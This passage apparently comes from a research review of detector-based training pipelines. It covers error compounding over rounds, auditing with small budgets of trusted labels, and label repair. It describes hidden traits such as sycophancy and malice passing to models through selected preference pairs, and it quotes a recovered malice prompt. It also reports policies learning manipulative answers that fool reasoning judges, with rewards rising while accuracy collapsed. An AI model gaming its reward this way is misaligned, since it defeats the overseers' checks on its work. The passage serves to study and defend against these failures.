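Even the reliable effects were small. A transfer of 0.035 means that the ratio of the probabilities of the two animals' names differs by about 7% between the paired students, which rarely changes a student's answer. When Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 settings, the judge's animal became more common in two of them, by about 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points, and neither increase is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. One reason answers rarely change is that a shift can affect one written form of a name, such as the lowercase "sloth", but not the capitalized form that usually starts the student's answer.

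Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with manners, using judges prompted to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. By the end of training, six of 12 settings showed reliable transfer, but in two of those the student had moved away from the judge's manner. The answers implied by the students' probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi consider this a safety risk. However, they tested the students by asking them to describe their own manner, so the results don't show that the students became ruder to users.

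### Ordinary text can carry a trait between different models

A shared base model matters less when the pairs contain ordinary text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) used logit-linear selection, which leaves the labels in a preference dataset unchanged and only selects which pairs to train on. It keeps the pairs where a trait prompt most increases a teacher's preference for the response already marked as chosen.

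Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs using a prompt for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and another 25,000 using a prompt for malice. DPO on the selected pairs strengthened the prompted trait in the teacher and in four unrelated models, compared with training on random pairs. The traits probably transferred to unrelated models because different models interpret ordinary text in similar ways, whereas preferences among random numbers are specific to each model.

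An expert could check every selected pair and agree with every label, because the trait comes from which pairs were selected. Hu and colleagues therefore searched for a system prompt that would best explain the preferences in the dataset as a whole. One prompt recovered from the malice data included the words "Your sole purpose is to deliver maximum suffering to others", while searches on random pairs almost always produced generic prompts. Apart from the random pairs, they tested only datasets built to contain a trait, so it is unclear how well the search would find one that arose by accident.

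Keeping the policy close to its starting point doesn't prevent this kind of transfer. Feng and colleagues used the same selection method and found that raising DPO's β from 0.04 to 0.16, which holds the policy closer to its starting point, strengthened the trait, while a β of 0.02 nearly eliminated it. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments with GRPO, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting point kept policies from learning to deceive the detector, but a developer can't assume that it also protects against hidden traits.

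### With a detector between teacher and policy

In all these experiments, the model with the trait directly supplied the student's training signal or selected its data. For a trait to pass through a detector, it must affect the teacher's labels, the detector must learn it from the seed, and the detector's output must then train the policy toward the trait.

Correct labels can block the trait at the start. If a question has one right answer, the correct label is the same whoever gives it. Two teachers with opposite tastes that labeled all 2,000 responses in the running example correctly would produce the same seed, and therefore the same detector. The trait could enter only through wrong labels, through the teacher's probabilities if the developer uses them, or through the choice of which responses to label. It could enter much more easily through a seed of judgments about which response is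 more helpful, because many of those choices have no right answer.

A small seed also hides weak preferences. Suppose half of the 2,000 responses have a casual tone, and the teacher's trait makes it label those "bad" one percentage point less often. About 21% of all the labels are "bad", so the standard error of the difference between the two halves is about 1.8 points. A one-point preference would usually be lost in this noise, but a strong one would not. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 27,000 labels.

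The detector's incidental preferences also have more influence when the developer trains on its scores instead of its flags. In the earlier example with a catch rate of 85%, 15.2% of the pairs made from flags had no real difference in quality. If the developer instead paired responses at random and ranked them by the detector's score, 68% of the pairs would contain two good responses or two bad ones, and the detector's incidental preferences would determine the ranking in most of those pairs. Rewarding the policy with raw scores under GRPO has a similar effect, because even a group of equally good answers produces a training signal.

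A probe that outputs only one number per response could still transfer traits, since a single score was enough in Kim and Choi's experiments. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) trained students to match a teacher's internal activations on a random subset of dimensions. Transfer weakened gradually as the subset shrank, and largely disappeared only with a single dimension. But those students copied activations directly, which is very different from learning from a probe's score.

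Kim and Choi's fine-tuned judges are the closest test of a trained detector. Each judge learned its preference from only 400 examples, and these judges passed it on reliably in 8 of 23 settings. However, the examples were explicit questions about animals, and the judges shared the student's base model. A detector trained on a teacher's labels of factual errors would pick up a much weaker version of any such preference.

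A detector built from a language model also inherits biases from that model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Gemma and Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, they needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs to close most of the gap between Gemma and Llama, far more than a typical seed contains. They did not train policies on the reward models' scores.

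A literature search found no experiment that follows an unrelated trait from a teacher, through a detector trained on its labels, to a policy trained on the detector's output. The existing evidence covers these steps only separately, so the size of the effect in a full pipeline is unknown. A developer could measure it with Kim and Choi's paired design. Two teachers with opposite traits would label the same seed, and the developer would train a detector and then a policy from each set of labels, repeating the process enough times to distinguish the trait's effect from chance.

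## Repeating the loop: when errors compound over rounds

A developer can run the pipeline more than once. The trained policy can write new responses, which the same detector turns into new pairs or rewards. The developer can also retrain the detector on its own labels, or use the trained policy as the next teacher.

Repeating the loop doesn't necessarily make errors grow. In the running example, the ideal detector produces a policy whose only remaining fault is a wrong date in 2.4% of responses. When that policy writes 1,000 new responses, the detector flags none of them, so the developer gets no new preference pairs. Under GRPO, every response earns the same reward, so there is no training signal. Wrong dates stay at 2.4% however many rounds the developer runs.

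Even a few false alarms change this. Suppose the detector also flags a random 3% of good responses. After the first round, all its flags are wrong, so the rejected response in every new pair is a good one. About 2.5% of the pairs rank a wrong date above a good response, and none do the reverse. As calculated earlier, one round of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 raises wrong dates to 3.3% of responses. But if each trained policy becomes the reference for the next round, the odds of a wrong date grow by a factor of exp(0.3), or 1.35, each round. Wrong dates then reach 10% after five rounds and 33% after ten, the same as after a single round with β = 0.01.

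Errors grow faster only if there is another cause. The policy may start to make new kinds of error, the detector may train on its own predictions, or a weaker labeler may replace the original teacher.

### Checkers that worsen as policies improve

A detector learns to recognize the faults in its seed examples, but a better policy makes different ones. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. As mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern.

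Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while stronger models tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. Harder problems probably don't explain why checkers reject a smaller share of stronger models' wrong solutions, because Zhou and colleagues found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and that share. Replacing a small checker with GPT-4o helped little when the solutions came from strong models.

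For example, suppose 20% of a policy's answers are wrong and the detector catches 68% of the wrong ones, with no false alarms. Then 7.4% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If training lowers the policy's error rate to 10% but the detector then catches only 17% of the wrong answers, 8.4% of the accepted answers are wrong, which makes them worse training data even though the policy has improved.

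Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not stages in the training of one model. Evidence from training itself is more limited but consistent with their findings. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a weak judge of medical answers. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

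*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar divergence for a process reward model, which scores each step of a task instead of only the result. When the model was trained on 10,000 of the agent's attempts, its scores kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose together, so comparing them did not reveal the problem.

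### Labels that change with the policy

The obvious remedy is to retrain the detector on the current policy's responses, but some labels also depend on the policy. Developers often label a reasoning step by having a model continue from it several times and checking the final answers. Under a common rule, the step counts as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that labeling a step by its continuations measures what the model does next as well as whether the step is right. A wrong step gets a good label if the model later corrects itself, and a right step gets a bad label if the model later fails. Suppose a model recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time. The step then has a 34% chance of a good label, because that is the chance that at least one of eight continuations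 recovers (1 − 0.95⁸). If training raises the recovery rate to 30%, the same wrong step has a 94% chance of a good label.

Xie and colleagues compared such labels with human ones, using seven models to write the continuations. The labels matched in only 61% to 67% of cases, and larger models did no better. Some of the mismatches may be human errors, since the human labels came from PRM800K, the dataset where about 20% of labels are reportedly wrong. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71% when the researchers used another language model to identify continuations that had succeeded by correcting the step, and counted those as failures.

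They then used the reward model to revise its own training labels. Wherever the model's score differed from the label by more than a set amount, they replaced the label with the score, and then they trained the model again. On finding errors in mathematical solutions, the model's average test score, which combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, was 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 with the filtered ones and 57.4 after the revisions. This method works only if most labels are already right, so that a strong disagreement is more likely to come from a bad label than from a bad prediction.

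### When a detector learns from its own guesses

In self-training, a model trains on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes the main danger, confirmation bias, in which the model overfits to its own wrong pseudo-labels. One of the paper's remedies is to include a minimum number of truly labeled examples in every training batch. According to *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), the bias is worse when true labels are scarce, and wrong pseudo-labels are most harmful early in training.

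Self-training can also reduce errors. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved when it does, using a version of the expansion idea that Lang and colleagues later applied to weak teachers. They assume that the pseudo-labels are wrong for less than a third of each class, here the truly good and the truly bad responses. Any group of responses no larger than the mislabeled share must also have enough neighbors in its own class. Together with those neighbors, it must make up at least c times as much of the class as it does alone, where c is above 3. Finally, only a small share of responses, μ, may be nearly identical to responses of the other class. A new model that fits the pseudo-labels and treats neighbors alike then satisfies:

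new error ≤ [2/(c − 1)] × old error + [2c/(c − 1)] × μ

In this bound, c can't exceed one divided by the largest mislabeled share in any class. If expansion is strong enough to reach that limit, and the error rate e is the same in both classes, c equals 1/e and the bound becomes:

new e ≤ (2e² + 2μ) / (1 − e)

Treating the bound as an equality gives a simple model of repeated rounds. With μ at 1%, a round leaves the error rate unchanged at two values, 2.1% and 31.2%. Below 31.2%, each round moves the error rate toward 2.1%. Above it, errors grow:

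| Starting error | After round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 25.7% | 20.4% | 13.0% |
| 32% | 33.1% | 35.6% | 42.6% | 66.6% |

The formula is an upper bound, so errors above the threshold may not grow in practice, but they aren't guaranteed to shrink. The low point is optimistic because it requires c to keep rising as errors become rarer. If c can't go above 6, errors settle at 4% instead.

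Other analyses also find thresholds. *Can Recommender Systems Teach Themselves?* (2026) derives a "breakdown point" for the share of bad examples that get past a filter. Above that point, errors can diverge. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) finds that further rounds help only if the amount of unlabeled data exceeds a level that depends on the initial model.

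The wrong dates in the running example are few enough, at a tenth of the bad responses and well under a third, but they closely resemble correct responses, which raises μ. In the formula, the stable low point disappears once μ exceeds 1/24, or about 4.2%. In a seed of 2,000, the 40 wrong dates and 44 nearly identical correct responses would be enough to exceed that level.

Even when self-training helps at first, too many rounds can hurt. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analyzed linear regression with more features than examples. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each later model learns from its predecessor's predictions on new examples. Every round removes some of the original noise but also loses some of the true signal. Their formulas give these errors for a fairly strong signal and twice as many features as examples:

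| Rounds of self-training | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

Two rounds are best here, and by the fourth most of the benefit is gone.

### Language models that reward their own answers

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) reports a similar rise and fall in reinforcement learning without true labels. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters answered each mathematics problem several times and was rewarded for answers that matched the majority. At first it did at least as well as a model trained on correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The researchers tried five ways of computing rewards from the model's own outputs and tuned each one, but training collapsed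 after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings.

Rewarding a policy for giving its majority answer makes that answer more common. If a round of training runs to its optimum under a KL penalty with weight β, the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of exp(1/β). With β = 1, a wrong date that the policy gives 55% of the time rises to 77% after one round, 90% after two and 96% after three. A correct majority answer would grow just as quickly, so the outcome depends on which answer the policy gave most often before training. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using its confidence as the reward, its answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer.

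*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a more hopeful theoretical result. In its setting, the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, leaving an error that depends on the amount of data. The result relies on the training signal adding information in each round, which a majority vote doesn't do when the voters share a mistake.

A separate detector drifts toward the policy's majority only if the developer retrains it on the policy's beliefs. He and colleagues note that a compiler doesn't become a weaker checker as the model improves. A detector trained on a seed is less dependable than a compiler because the policy may make more of the errors the detector misses, even if the detector's weights stay fixed.

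### When a weaker labeler takes over

Replacing the teacher can make later detectors miss faults that earlier ones caught. The ideal detector in the example catches 90% of faults. Suppose the trained policy becomes the next teacher each round, and each new teacher catches only nine-tenths of the faults that its predecessor did. The catch rate falls to 81%, then 73%, then 66%. Using the original teacher for each new seed would keep it at 90%. Unrelated traits may also strengthen over rounds. In experiments by Magistrali and colleagues, this happened with fine-tuning but not with DPO.

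A model can learn from its own outputs for many rounds if a good checker selects them. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) describes a model trained on another model's answers to arithmetic problems. Without a checker, it did worse than the model that wrote the answers, even with 50 times as much training data. It did better once a measure of the checker's quality passed about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is perfect.

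*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a linear model, repeated rounds of generating, filtering and retraining bring the model to the checker's own estimate of the truth, wherever the model started. A stricter checker speeds this up but doesn't change the final result. With a slightly biased checker, the model can improve for a while and then stall or get worse, and with a badly biased one, it ends up worse than it began.

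Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its own images that a checker rated most realistic. Its final distance from real images was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the checker had learned from those same 60,000 images, so it supplied information that the original 500 lacked. With checkers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or began to get worse.

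### Training a detector and a generator against each other

A detector can also improve over rounds if something outside the loop keeps its labels accurate. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of unsupported claims together with a generator rewarded for writing claims the detector misses. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the detector first learned from human-labeled examples. The generator then earned the most reward for false claims that the detector caught rarely, but at least some of the time. The detector then trained on these claims, mixed with faithful answers, and the cycle repeated.

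The generator could earn reward by writing true answers instead of hallucinations, since the detector would correctly leave them unflagged. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues used questions that each had a known answer and a source document. They counted a response as a hallucination only if it lacked the known answer or named something that appeared in neither the question nor the document. Without these checks, the generator's reward was perfect but none of ten sampled "hallucinations" was real, compared with nine of ten when the checks were used.

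On RAGTruth, a benchmark with human labels, the detector's average F1 score rose from 70.1 before self-play to 72.9, 73.8 and 74.3 after the three rounds. F1 combines the detector's catch rate with the share of its flags that were right. GPT-4o scored 74.5. The gains shrank each round, and most of the improvement came from one of the three tasks, describing structured data. The score on summaries fell slightly in the last round.

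The generator had to keep changing for the gains to last. In a test with a smaller model and another benchmark, the detector's average score rose from 82.5 to 83.8 and then 84.4. With a fixed generator, it rose to 83.3 and then dropped to 73.6. Yang and colleagues didn't use the detector to train a policy, so their results don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the cases the detector still missed.

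### When to refresh the seed and when to stop

A new seed is most useful when the policy has begun to make faults that the old seed doesn't contain. The responses should come from the current policy, since a detector that catches an older or weaker model's mistakes may miss those of its successor. Using the same model for the continuations in every round keeps labels on reasoning steps comparable.

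The new seed should supplement the old one, not replace it. Suppose the developer in the example has the teacher label 2,000 responses from the policy after its first round. About 49 contain wrong dates, and the teacher labels all of them good. It also mislabels a random 5% of the other 1,951 as bad, so the new seed has about 98 "bad" labels, all wrong. A detector trained on this seed alone could again treat wrong dates as a sign of quality. The original seed still has 342 correct labels on ordinary faults, which also help the detector catch those faults if they return.

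A rising reward doesn't justify another round, since the reward kept rising in the experiments by He and colleagues while accuracy collapsed. The share of flagged responses is more informative. If the detector is known to flag 3% of good responses, and it flags only about 3% of what the policy now writes, nearly all of its flags are false alarms. Another round with the same detector would then mostly train the policy to avoid whatever triggers the false alarms. Any faults that remain are among the unflagged responses, and independent labels are needed to find the ones that the teacher can't recognize. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models trained on their own majority answers in which true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose which problems to label rather than picking them at random.

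## Auditing with a small budget of independent labels

To find out whether training worked, a developer usually has a strong AI model grade the policy's answers, and the strongest model at hand is often the teacher. This test counts every error inherited from the teacher as a success. The teacher in the running example labels all wrong dates good and 5% of faultless responses bad, so it would grade three versions of the policy like this:

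| Policy | Responses that are truly bad | Responses the teacher labels bad |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 21.1% |
| After training, with 24 wrong dates per 1,000 | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| After training, with 200 wrong dates per 1,000 | 20% | 4.0% |

The third policy is as unreliable as the untrained one, but it gets the best grade because it writes fewer good responses for the teacher to mark down by mistake.

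Correcting for the teacher's error rates doesn't help if those rates were measured on the seed. With a false-alarm rate a and a miss rate m, the true share of bad responses is (share labeled bad − a) / (1 − a − m). On the seed, a is 5% and m is 14.5%, which gives an estimate of about zero for the second policy. But that policy's only remaining faults are wrong dates, and the teacher misses all of them, so its miss rate on this policy is 100%.

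### What an AI grader can and can't reveal

Grading by the teacher does reveal errors that arose in the detector. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a strong open model, the teacher, score responses. They fine-tuned smaller judges on about 164,000 of those scores, then trained policies against the judges with GRPO. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, the policies' rewards kept rising while the teacher's scores for them fell. A developer who compared the rewards with the teacher's scores would know to stop training.

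When the judges reasoned before scoring, the policies also scored very well under the teacher. The researchers read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to write manipulative answers that earned high scores without doing the task. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also overrated these answers. It preferred a policy with only 8 billion parameters to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

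A teacher may also favor a policy because it resembles the teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Preference Leakage* by training students on the outputs of different models and having each of those models judge the students. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both judges. For example, if each student wins 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other, the score is 24%. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the score was 23.6% when students were fine-tuned on their teachers' outputs, but 5.2% when the teachers only labeled pairs for DPO, which is closer to the pipeline here. There was almost no leakage for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and among question types, leakage was lowest on mathematical questions.

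Changing the judge's instructions did little to reduce this bias. In a separate test on human-labeled comparisons, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 erred in favor of related students than against them. The difference was 17.8 points with the original prompt and 18.3 with a revised one. Calibrating the scores on held-out examples reduced it to 7.3.

Another common check is to repeat the evaluation with a different judge. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) graded its policies' responses with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and then again with GPT-4.1. Its training method came first on all four benchmarks both times. This makes it unlikely that a quirk of one judge produced the result, but it doesn't rule out an error that both judges share, since AI labelers often make the same mistakes.

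### Features as Rewards: a large pipeline graded by its own teacher

Prasad and colleagues, mentioned at the start, ran one of the most complete pipelines of this kind. To get Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to invent fewer facts, they had it write long answers to about 21,000 questions in fields such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the factual claims, about 65 per answer, and checked each one twice by web search. The researchers kept a verdict only when both checks agreed. Of nearly 5 million claims, 65.5% were supported, 22.9% were not, and 11.6% had no clear verdict. The seed was therefore large, and the savings came later, during reinforcement learning.

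The researchers trained four probes on Gemma's activations. The first finds claims in a text, and the second predicts whether Gemini would call a claim unsupported. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy must write a sentence that maintains, retracts or corrects it. The other two probes predict Gemini's grades for retractions and corrections, and their scores are the main part of the reward.

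These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text, not the activations of the policy itself. Training therefore can't raise the reward by changing the policy's activations without changing its text. The policy could still learn to write text that misleads the probes.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 new questions, but this describes the policy together with the probes that monitor it. For each flagged claim, the system writes 32 possible retractions or corrections, picks the most common action, and uses the candidate that the probes score highest. The reduction has three parts:

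| Source | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained policy makes fewer false claims | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in the text prevent later false claims | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolve the flagged claims | 13 |

Someone who used the trained policy without the probes would get only the first part. Most of the second part doesn't depend on training. Prasad and colleagues report in a blog post that the untrained model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, already achieved 24.9 points of it.

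The detector looked better in validation than in use. On held-back claims, the second probe had an AUC of 0.94. In the full system, with corrections inserted into the text, the probes caught 56% of the hallucinations, and 85% of their flags were right. The AUC and the catch rate measure different things, since only the catch rate depends on a threshold. The second probe also worked under different conditions. In validation, it received claims that Gemini had marked out, while in use it depended on the first probe to find them and read the trained policy's activations instead of the original model's.

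The published results can also be used to check whether the policy learned to favor hallucinations that the probes miss. Without inserted corrections, hallucinations that the probes caught fell by 12% during training, from 10.9 to 9.6 per answer, and those they missed fell by 6.5%, from 6.6 to 6.2. The missed hallucinations fell more slowly, but they still fell, so there is no sign here of the collapse that exploitable errors caused in other experiments.

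False alarms taught the policy to abandon true claims. Before training, the model maintained 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. After training, it maintained almost none, because maintaining a claim earned no reward. The system made about one false alarm of this kind per answer, and the 58% figure already counts the resulting errors against the system.

None of the cost figures includes the labels that the probes learned from. The estimate of $344,064 for using Gemini as the reward assumes one web search, at 3.5 cents, for each of 32,768 samples in each of 300 training steps. The $3,818 spent on the probes' rewards paid for 128 GPUs for 12.4 hours. (The blog post gives about $2,500 for the training.) At the same price per search, and with one search per call to Gemini, the probes' training labels would have cost roughly $58,000. Including them reduces the saving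 on a single run from about ninetyfold to about sixfold, though later runs could reuse the probes.

Gemini also graded the final policy. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation reused the prompts and tools of the data collection, so most labels are "internally consistent by construction." The 58% reduction is in hallucinations that Gemini recognizes. This is less worrying than it would be if Gemini had relied on memory, because it could search the web for a date it didn't know. But a claim that Gemini wrongly accepts would count as correct in the seed, the reward and the final score.

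To look for such mistakes, the researchers checked more than 500 random examples by hand over the course of the project, repeating the web searches and judging whether each label fit. The paper doesn't report how many labels were wrong, so readers can't use the audit to judge how far to trust the 58%. A count would have settled much of the question. If 25 of 500 labels had been wrong, for instance, the error rate would very likely be between 3.4% and 7.3%. Goodfire, the company behind the work, has published a viewer with answers from before and after training. Anyone can check the claims in those answers, but they are a selection, and the viewer highlights only the hallucinations that the system detected.

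### Where to look

An audit should cover several stages of the pipeline, because each shows a different kind of error. In the running example, 100 independent checks at each stage would turn up this many wrong dates on average:

| Stage | What the checks measure | Wrong dates per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed responses labeled good | The teacher's misses | 2.5 |
| Pool responses not flagged | The detector's misses | 2.4 |
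| Chosen responses | Faults that training rewards | 2.4 |
| The trained policy's outputs | Faults the policy has kept or learned | 2.4 to 20 |
| Flagged responses | False alarms | 0 |

Flagged responses contain many faults, and auditing only those responses can show that the flags are reliable. But it can't find any examples of a blind spot, however many responses the experts check.

Once an expert finds a fault in a response, the developer can trace its source by running the teacher and the detector on that response. If the teacher labels the response good, the seed probably contains the same mistake. If the teacher flags the fault but the detector doesn't, the seed may have too few examples of it, or the detector may lack the information to recognize it. If both flag it, the cause is in how the developer set the threshold, built the pairs or trained the policy.

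To keep their labels independent, the experts shouldn't see the teacher's verdict before giving their own, or ask the teacher model to summarize the sources. Cases with no clear answer need their own category. In the Gemma experiment, about one claim in nine fell into that category and was excluded from the hallucination rate.

The audit should use outputs sampled the same way as those users will receive. In the *ErrOPD* experiments, students that had copied a planted error looked nearly perfect when they always gave their most likely output. Drawing each output from a different prompt also helps, because answers to the same prompt often share a mistake.

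### How many outputs to check

If a share r of the outputs has a fault, the chance that n random outputs include at least one is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

After the first round of training in the example, 2.4% of outputs have a wrong date. The experts would need to check 122 random outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If they find none, the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 2.4%, but not that it is zero.

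One wrong date proves that the fault exists but is weak evidence of how common it is. A sample of 500 would contain about 12 wrong dates, which puts the true rate between roughly 1.4% and 4.1%. This range is narrow enough to show that wrong dates are a real but limited problem.

A small audit is good at catching a policy that exploits a blind spot, but it is too imprecise to measure the slight enrichment that selection alone produces. The developer would need about 17,600 checks on each side to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 2.0% in the pool from 2.4% in the trained policy. If the policy had started replacing other faults with wrong dates and the rate had risen to 11%, about 115 checks on each side would be enough.

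Stratified sampling, which draws a set number of outputs from each category, gets more information from the same budget. Suppose a fifth of the policy's outputs contain a specific date, and 12.2% of those have a wrong one. Checking 24 outputs with dates then gives a 95% chance of finding an error. If the developer checks 250 outputs with dates and 250 without, the overall rate is the sum of each group's rate times its share of outputs, or 0.2 × 12.2% + 0.8 × 0% = 2.4%. The standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 500 random checks.

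The categories can cover names, numbers, quotations and causal claims as well as dates. But they only help with faults someone has thought of, so part of the budget should always go to a plain random sample.

### Combining many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

An audit can also make use of cheap labels without taking them at face value. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, prediction-powered inference combines a small labeled sample with predictions on a large unlabeled one. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. To estimate the share of bad responses, it takes the cheap labels' answer and corrects it by the average error found in the audit:

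estimate = share flagged in the whole pool + average of (true label − flag) in the audited sample

A bad response or a flag counts as 1, and a good response or no flag as 0. Suppose the ideal detector flags 18% of a pool of 100,000 responses from before training. Experts then check a random 500 and find 10 bad responses that the detector missed and no false alarms. The correction is 10/500, or 2 percentage points, which raises the estimated share of bad responses to 20%, the true rate.

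The detector also makes the estimate much more precise. Five hundred expert checks alone would give an estimate of 20% with a standard error of 1.8 points. With the detector, the standard error is about 0.6 points, because the experts' labels are needed only to measure the detector's mistakes, which are much rarer than bad responses. An audit without the detector would need about 4,000 checks to be this precise.

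After training, the detector no longer helps. It flags none of the policy's outputs, so the estimate comes entirely from the 12 wrong dates that the experts find in 500 outputs. Using the teacher's labels instead would still give an estimate that is right on average, but its standard error would be 1.2 points, compared with 0.7 for the audit alone. The teacher flags 4.9% of outputs, all of them good, so the audit would have to correct for those false alarms as well as count the missed dates.

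A refinement called PPI++ avoids this loss by giving the cheap labels a weight, w:

estimate = w × share flagged in the whole pool + average of (true label − w × flag) in the audited sample

A weight of one gives the original method, and a weight of zero gives an ordinary audit. The developer chooses the weight based on how well the automatic labels predict the true ones in the data. For the teacher's labels after training, the best weight is close to zero because those labels carry almost no information about wrong dates.

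Even strong models can predict human preferences poorly. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of comparisons between chatbots. If wins and losses are balanced and the mistakes are symmetric, adding labels of that quality to 500 human judgments would give about the same precision as 578 human judgments, provided the model's labels are given the best weight. At a weight of one, they would make the estimate less precise than the human judgments alone. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the model and people will agree, and using the model's labels only there.

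These methods normally assume that the audited responses are a random sample of the pool. If experts instead search for errors, as they should when they want to repair the pipeline, the sample will contain a higher proportion of errors than the pool, and the correction will be too large. A developer can adjust for this only by recording each response's probability of being picked and weighting the response by the inverse of that probability.

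### Repairing the labels

Adding 12 newly found examples of wrong dates to the seed may not fix the detector, because the seed already has 40 responses with wrong dates labeled good. Only 23% of such responses would then be labeled bad, so a detector that learned the frequencies would still pass them all. Counting each new example four times would raise the weighted share to 55%, which is barely enough. It is better to correct the old labels as well. If a fifth of the seed's 2,000 responses contain dates, experts can find all 40 mistakes by checking only those 400.

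The labels don't need to be perfect for this to work. If the date-lookup program corrected 32 of the 40 labels and its misses were random, a detector that can recognize wrong dates would still learn to flag them all.

When natural examples are scarce, the developer can make more by changing the dates in good responses. The labels are then correct by construction, but the altered responses may not resemble the policy's own mistakes. The lie detectors tested by Hollinsworth and colleagues had this weakness, catching most lies told under instruction but few spontaneous ones.

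After the repair, the developer has to retrain the detector, score the pool again and rebuild the preference pairs before retraining the policy. The final test needs a fresh sample because the outputs that guided the repair are no longer a fair test of it, just as the teacher's labels weren't a fair test of the first policy. With a budget of 500 checks, the developer might use 250 to find faults and save the rest for the final test.

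*CleanRM*, the method that estimates separate error rates for each response, puts a few clean labels to work on the whole dataset, and the improvement in its reward models carried over to policies. Pan and colleagues trained reward models on a safety dataset with simulated label errors, used them to train two policies with GRPO, and measured how safely the policies responded on three benchmarks. Higher scores are safer, and TrainRef is the strongest rival method:

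| Policy | Benchmark | No correction | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-8B | FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

Having clean labels mattered less than how a method used them. On HelpSteer, *CleanRM* reached an R² of 0.343. TrainRef, which also uses clean labels, reached 0.291, and SelectiveRM, which doesn't, reached 0.286. An older method with clean labels reached only 0.076. On UltraFeedback, *CleanRM* stopped improving once it had about 60% of the clean labels set aside for it, which is 3% of the training data. Extra clean labels made almost no difference at a simulated error rate of 5%, but a clear difference at 15%.

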